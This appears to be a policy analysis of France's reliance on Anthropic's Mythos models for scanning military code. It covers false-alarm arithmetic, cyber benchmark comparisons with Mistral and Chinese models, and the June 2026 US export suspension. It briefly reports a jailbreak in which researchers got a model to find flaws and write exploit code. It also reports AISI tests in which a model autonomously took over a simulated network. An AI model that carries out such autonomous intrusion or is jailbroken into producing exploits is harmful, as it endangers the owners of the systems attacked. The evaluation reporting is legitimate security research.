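### Why false alarms matter so much

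A model could have passed the FreeBSD test by calling every function vulnerable. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six models the repaired version of the function, three times each. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe every time, and Codestral did so once. Three models that had found the original flaw every time never recognised the repair. Their wrong answers usually relied on an attacker supplying a negative length, which is impossible because FreeBSD stores that length as an unsigned integer.

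Flaws are rare, so mistakes of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a code base has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a model catches 90% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

- true alerts: 90% of 10 = 9
- false alerts: 5% of 9,990 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. If an engineer needs two hours to check each one, the army would spend about 1,000 hours confirming nine flaws. Raising the catch rate to 100% would find only one more flaw. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would remove about 490 false alerts, leaving nine real flaws among 19 alerts. A test that counts only the flaws a model finds can therefore make a nearly unusable scanner look as good as Mythos.

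Companies usually quote a different figure, the share of alerts that turn out to be wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported a false positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was using Mythos, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If that is a share of alerts, about seven in ten were real, a far higher share than in the example above. The rate fell as the company taught the model about the systems it was searching. Cisco, which makes network equipment, said the leading models made wrong claims so often that their output was worthless without review.

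A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that builds exploits well should also raise fewer false alarms. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. SecurityWeek reported similar results from tests by the security company XBOW. In those tests, Mythos rejected false alarms better than its predecessors, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria.

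### What the spring tests found

In spring 2026, the evidence on finding flaws in whole code bases was mixed, and some of it supported Mensch. AISLE had been searching live software since mid-2025 with models from several developers. By April, maintainers and other outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it found in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one release of OpenSSL. Fort said the company's best results came from models that weren't Anthropic's. In a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he cited an academic ranking at Berkeley that put AISLE first in three of eight categories. Fort has a product to sell, but independent maintainers credited AISLE with these flaws. A good system built around ordinary models can evidently find serious flaws unaided, although they may not be the ones Mythos would have found.

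The curl project comes closer to a direct comparison, because its maintainers had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than the earlier tools had. But a code base that other AI tools have already searched has few easy flaws left to find. Army code that no AI has scanned could give a very different result.

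In a separate replication by the security firm Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 never did, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. So a publicly available model could match Mythos on that flaw, but the failure of another leading model weakens the claim that every developer was progressing together.

Epoch AI also counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations made public. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, which weakens the increase as evidence for Mythos, because older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

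Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in building exploits, as Anthropic's own Firefox experiment had already suggested. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

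*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also told the model to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test can't show how the model would fare against a well-protected army system.

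If Mensch meant OpenAI when he referred to an American competitor, his phrase "exactly the same thing" was roughly true of an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5. Some comparisons used that early version, but the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing members in April was much better at exploits. His word "linear" is also hard to reconcile with a model seven months ahead of a straight trend line.

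### Where the models stood in late 2026

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol got further than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. By then, Mensch was right that a second American developer had a comparable model. That helps the French army only a little, because it would still have to send its code to an American company.

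The Chinese open-weight models matter more because the army could run them itself. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

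Kimi K3, the next Chinese model to take the lead, fell short of the best American models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, given descriptions of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, never produced an exploit that let an attacker run their own code. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the American models 28.5. Kimi K3's result was about level with Opus 4.6's in February and below Mythos Preview's. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measured ability rather than willingness to help. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reached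 a similar conclusion. The model did relevant research on vulnerabilities but solved nothing in the harder of Irregular's test suites.

Chinese models are much closer on detection. The code-scanning company Semgrep tested whether models could spot places where a program fails to check that users are allowed to see the data they request. Its score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Opus 4.6, the best Claude model tested, scored 37%, both low, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said that Mythos's real strength was turning suspected flaws into verified exploits at scale, and that no open-weight model was close to it.

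By November the Chinese models were winning some tests. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of a set of newly built web applications, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, ahead of every Google, xAI and OpenAI model in the test. But A Security didn't test Mythos, and it gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, so the models didn't have to decide where to look.

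Mistral released the first preview of its new flagship, Large 4, in October. Mensch said it was above the Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber", but Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* noted that he named neither the models nor the benchmarks. Independent scores were available from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company whose Cyber Index is an average of three tests. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* published these results:

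| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (US) | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (China) | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna (US) | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (China) | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview (France) | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

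Large 4 has the best score on CyberGym-E2E and the worst on each of the other two tests. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 scored near zero on CyberGym-E2E, but they declined some tasks on safety grounds. Without that test, Astra would lead the table with an average of 50% and Large 4 would come last with 33.5%. A refusal is still a failure for someone trying to scan code, but Anthropic loosens these restrictions in Mythos, so Opus 5.5's score there doesn't indicate how Mythos would do.

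Mistral also reports that Large 4 solves 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score in April, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Journal du Net had Large 4 audit code with planted flaws, and judged it strong on cybersecurity and weaker on programming, in *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. On 29 October Mistral published the weights of a version it had improved after tests with governments and companies, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Mistral presents the model as a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities on a customer's own machines.

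These results make Large 4 a credible scanner and perhaps the best from outside the United States and China. But they don't include a test on the flaws that Mensch swore Mistral's models could find, or a comparison between Large 4 and any version of Mythos.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Mensch complained of "the marketing of fear", meaning that a competitor was presenting a common ability as an extraordinary danger. Other critics have also accused Anthropic of fearmongering. Fort called Anthropic's results real and Mythos almost certainly outstanding, but thought the company had overstated how exclusive the model's abilities were. Anthropic does benefit from the alarm, because describing a model as too dangerous to release makes it sound worth paying for.

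Anthropic says its warning never depended on Mythos staying unique. It said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, SC Media reported, so it gave defenders a head start. That forecast is surprisingly close to Mensch's view, and the two disagree mainly about whether other companies already had such models in May. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks, which it would be unlikely to publish if it were trying to frighten people.

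The charge is fair for finding flaws but much weaker for building exploits. Anthropic's announcement understated how well older and cheaper models could already find flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just hype, and that making the models widely available would force everyone to repair software much faster.

Strubel's second-hand judgement that Mythos was "moins une rupture qu'une étape marquante" (less a break than a notable step) has held up better than Mensch's version. A seven-month lead is a big step, but OpenAI's progress by July shows that it wasn't a lasting break. Strubel was less accurate in saying that a complete attack still had to be run by humans. AISI had reported that same month that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

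### What a lag of some months would mean for army code

The FreeBSD flaw went unnoticed for 17 years. If army code contains similar flaws, finding them in December instead of June will usually make no difference unless an enemy finds one in between. The chance of that depends largely on which model the enemy uses.

If attackers download Kimi K3, the army could use the same model, and it has the advantage of holding its own source code. The danger comes from attackers with a better model, such as an intelligence service with early access to a developer's unreleased model, or hackers with stolen access to an American one. If the army's scanner is six months behind theirs, it will still be behind next year, because their models will improve too.

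The delay matters most for software that the army could fix quickly. If it can repair a web server in a week, waiting six months for a better scanner leaves the flaw open about 27 times as long. If repairing and retesting a weapon takes two years, the same wait leaves the flaw open only a quarter longer. This should partly reassure those who want to keep Mythos away from weapons code, since the delay adds proportionally least to the exposure of the code they most want to protect.

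The army could scan with Large 4 or a Chinese model in the meantime. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws only Mythos can find.

### A blind test France could run

France could find out with a test in which neither the models nor the people checking their work know the answers in advance. A Security's newly planted flaws are one way to do this. The security company Hacktron, which works with OpenAI, used another in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini. It took 15 flaws that the maintainers of Fider, a web application for collecting user feedback, had fixed after the models' training ended. Eight models then searched the same code with the same tools and no internet connection. The open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

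Inesia, France's institute for evaluating AI, would be a natural organiser of such a test. It already brings together ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, as Strubel told the inquiry (Assemblée nationale transcript). It could commission programs that resemble military software, such as a message-routing system in old-fashioned C. The programs must contain no secrets, because Mythos runs only on outside machines. Specialists would plant 100 flaws of varying difficulty, add correctly repaired functions as decoys, and keep the list of flaws secret.

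Each model would then judge short extracts of code, about half of them free of flaws. Next, it would search the whole code base without hints. Finally, it would receive descriptions of some flaws and try to exploit them in a sealed environment. All the models would have the same tools and budget, and their agents would have no internet access. Engineers would check the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and record how long each false alarm took to dismiss. ENISA, which has access to Mythos, could run that model's part of the test if its terms with Anthropic allow it.

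The more flaws models are tested on, the more precisely their scores can be compared. A Security's test used 14, so the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. With 100 flaws, a model that finds 80 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.08). That is too imprecise to separate models with similar scores, but good enough to show whether a French model is nearly as good as Mythos or far behind.

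A second round, limited to models running on the army's own machines, could use real flaws that army engineers had fixed but never published. If Mistral's model and the Chinese ones did about as well on this code as on the imitation, the army could be more confident that Mythos's results on the imitation indicated what it would find in real military software.

Inesia should also publish how many flaws both models find. Mythos and Large 4 might each find 80 of the 100 flaws, but only 65 of the same ones. Despite the equal scores, an army that used only Large 4 would miss 15 flaws that Mythos had found. Mensch's claim would hold in such a test only if Large 4 missed none of the flaws Mythos found.

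## Whether access can be cut off and dependence undone

On 12 June 2026, exactly a month after Mensch testified, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Both models had been released three days earlier. Mensch had told the deputies that a supplier could refuse France access to imported AI, and the order supports that claim. It is much weaker evidence for his word "irremediable", because the government withdrew the order 18 days later.

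### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, 11:21 pm in Paris. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting any Mythos or Fable model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawfare explains that American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

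Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working. Some members of Project Glasswing also kept Mythos Preview, the only version that existed when Mensch spoke. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed they still had it. The article lists ENISA among those that lost access, but the agency was still negotiating terms and may not have had access yet.

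Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, as Just Security notes, but using one on an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

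Lawyers found problems with both. Harvard Law Review pointed out that Lutnick had used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict every foreigner. Mayer Brown added that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not cover remote use at all (Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*). Lawfare, however, called the legal framework plausible on its face.

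A weak legal basis for the order didn't help customers, because Anthropic complied the same evening, though it said it disagreed. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation procedure the law requires and whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They asked for a reply by 26 June, two weeks after the suspension began. A French ministry relying on American courts or Congress would probably have waited longer than the suspension lasted.

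### Why Washington acted

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company later said that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. heise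 online reported a further accusation, that Anthropic had let China access Mythos.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was essentially a request for the model to read a code base and fix its flaws, which is almost exactly what an army would use a scanner for. It also said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

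Whatever the real reason for the suspension, foreign customers did not cause it and could not have prevented it, and being from an allied country did not protect them. The June order is a good argument for Strubel's advice to look at a foreign state's leverage rather than its intentions.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, Anthropic announced that access was back.

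Foreign users of Mythos may have waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to restore access for the rest of Glasswing, including its international members. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, says that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved even after Washington eased the restrictions. A French army team using Mythos would therefore have waited at least the nineteen days that Fable 5 users did.

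The settlement also required Anthropic to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives nobody a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

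Mensch could fairly call the episode a validation of his warning, since customers lost the model overnight. But its quick return is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic had to cut off everyone, so American companies and defenders lost their tools too, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle. If American companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the people best placed to complain would still have access. The approved list of 26 June already worked somewhat like that.

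### How France's AI and Digital Council read it

France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published its reaction, *Dependence Day?* (2026), on 15 June, while both models were still off. *Dependence Day?* called the suspension the moment when the kill switch materialised. The council considered a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as cloud hosting and office software unlikely, but gave two earlier, smaller examples. Adobe decided in October 2019 to suspend its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, can no longer use American digital services.

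The Council saw the order as part of Washington's rivalry with China. It argued that the United States wanted to stop Chinese developers from training models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Lutnick chose a rule about foreign military intelligence, which fits a concern with China, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic gave distillation as the reason. The Council also said the suspension applied to non-American users, which was the order's aim but not its effect.

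Its proposals resembled Mensch's. It called for a European preference in public purchasing, more orders from large European companies, and computing power set aside for European developers. It also said France should recruit foreign engineers affected by the American restrictions. It called for France and the EU to build frontier models themselves, using part of the capacity of public supercomputers such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany.

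Most of this would take years. An army would benefit sooner from the Council's call for rules on portability and interoperability, which make it easier to switch suppliers, and from its warning that hosting American services in French data centres doesn't prevent an American cut-off.

### A French army team in June

Suppose a French army team of 20 programmers maintains a logistics system and has been scanning it with Mythos. The model has found 400 flaws, and the team has repaired 250 of them when every version of Mythos becomes unavailable on the night of 12 June.

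The 250 repairs stay in place. The team still has the reports on the other 150 flaws if it saved copies on its own machines. Engineers can work from these reports and rerun each demonstration to see whether the attack still works. They can't ask Mythos to look for variants of a flaw or check whether a repair has introduced a new one, so the work gets slower and somewhat riskier.

Meanwhile the programmers keep changing the software. If each changes 100 lines a day, the team produces 24,000 unscanned lines in the 12 working days before access returns. Reading those lines once would take about 312,000 tokens, or $2.50 at the current price of Mythos 5.2. The team could therefore catch up quickly and cheaply if it could hold back its releases until July. If it had to release an urgent change before then, it would have to rely on its own reviewers or a weaker model.

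A new kind of attack would be harder to deal with. If researchers published one on 20 June, the team would want to search all its old code that day for places where it might work, because attackers would be reading the same publication. But a weaker model might do this search fairly well, because it would have a published description of what to look for.

Nineteen days is also short compared with the time many organisations take to install patches. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. A three-week gap in scanning would hardly affect a team that slow. It would affect a faster team more, and it would hurt any team in the weeks before a war, when Naëgelen expects massive cyberattacks and programmers would be rushing out changes.

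Losing a cloud service is much worse at first than losing a scanner. If the army's logistics system ran on an American cloud and the provider cut it off, soldiers couldn't order fuel. Losing software updates does damage more slowly. The software still runs, but each time its maker publishes a fix for other customers, attackers learn about a flaw that the army can't repair. When an army loses a scanner, its systems keep running and attackers learn nothing new. The harm comes from flaws that nobody on the army's side is finding, and it grows as attackers' models improve.

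Mythos may still be easier for Washington to withhold than cloud services. Cutting off Europe's cloud services would lose American companies a large part of their foreign revenue. Withholding Mythos would affect far fewer customers, since only about 200 organisations were in Glasswing in June.

### What would make the dependence last

"Irremediable" clearly doesn't describe a single scan, since even a large one can take less time than the June suspension lasted. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the American contractor Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 code bases, in 12 days.

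But Booz Allen also says that a review of that size used to take a bigger team several months. Mensch has a point here, because if the French army replaced that team with one analyst and a subscription, it would save money every year but have only the analyst if it lost the subscription. People who have spent five years approving a model's findings may not have learned to find flaws by reading code. Training their replacements would take years, even if Anthropic restored access within weeks.

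Tools can also tie a team to one model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in June to look for every internal tool, automated workflow and AI agent that could call the suspended models, even indirectly, and to check their data rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before switching to another model. A military team would have to do all this and also measure how often the new model raises false alarms on the team's own code. The work is tedious, but it takes only weeks or months, and one tool can work with several developers' models, as AISLE's scanner does.

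A rival supplier would take the longest to replace. If the army, its contractors and French banks all bought Mythos because it was the best, no French company would earn enough from scanning to build a good alternative. Each buyer's choice would be sensible, and any one of them could leave on its own, but if they all had to leave at once, they would have no good replacement. This is probably the strongest version of Mensch's argument, and it applies much more to France as a whole than to any one army team. It can't fully explain why French intelligence kept Palantir, though, because a French competitor existed.

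France isn't in that position with scanners, because it has Mistral. Mensch's adjective would become accurate if the army let its own skills decline, built its tools around Mythos and stopped buying from French developers. The army could avoid all three and still use Mythos on some of its code.

### Preparing for a cut-off

Having several suppliers is the usual protection, but Washington can restrict more than one American supplier at once. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that during the weeks when Mythos 5 was off, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. A French team that had planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's would have been unable to use either. It could still have used the older GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, since Washington restricted only the newest models. Those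 are a decent fallback for three weeks, though Washington could restrict them too.

Running an open-weight model on the army's own machines avoids the risk of losing access. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case, but those flaws were simple, and open models generally trail closed ones by several months. The army would also have to install the model in advance, because approving a new system for sensitive data can take longer than 19 days. A team that started downloading one on 13 June might not have had it ready until after Mythos came back.

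The ministry would be wise to run Mythos and the fallback model continuously on the same unclassified code, and to switch Mythos off for a week every few months. Engineers would then find out which tools break, how many flaws the fallback misses and whether they can still review code by hand. If each exercise went worse than the last, the ministry would know it was becoming dependent on Mythos, and would still have access to it and time to hire people.

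Contracts can help a little. Spencer Fane recommends that customers require suppliers to warn them of pending government action, help them move to another model, and prove that they have a substitute ready. Even a few days' warning would let a team finish its most urgent scans, but Anthropic itself had only about 90 minutes. A contract with Anthropic also can't bind the US government, and compensation wouldn't repair any software.

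### Newer versions that arrive late

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5, which was released on 9 June. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days, and the European Commission confirmed that ENISA would not get it. The delay came partly from the negotiations and partly from the June order, so it doesn't prove that anyone wanted Europe to have the older model. Either way, ENISA's testers were learning what Mythos 5 could do after a newer version had already been released.

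Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, did not get the new version either, according to Bloomberg's source. But it later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A foreign government's access can therefore change from one version to the next, which makes it hard for an army to plan around any particular model.

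The US government has priority access to new frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give it access up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has promised government partners expanded early access to its most important models, and staff to work alongside the testers. Companies may decline in principle, but Kessler told Congress that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do. How the framework works in practice is still unclear, and The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details.

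American agencies would have had a lead of about four months over ENISA if they had received a model like Mythos 5 30 days before its release and ENISA had still waited three months after it. The stated purpose of early access is to test models and their safeguards. No public evidence shows that agencies have used it to search allies' software for flaws, but a French officer planning for the next 20 years would have to consider the possibility. Anthropic has also agreed to take part in a US government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Its announcement doesn't make clear whether flaws found in customers' private code could end up there, and the French army would need an answer before submitting its code.

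The gap widened for military code in December, when Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. Approved customers may use it there on projects that fall under American arms export rules. An American team can now scan weapons software with the newest Mythos on a system its government accepts, but French teams have no equivalent.
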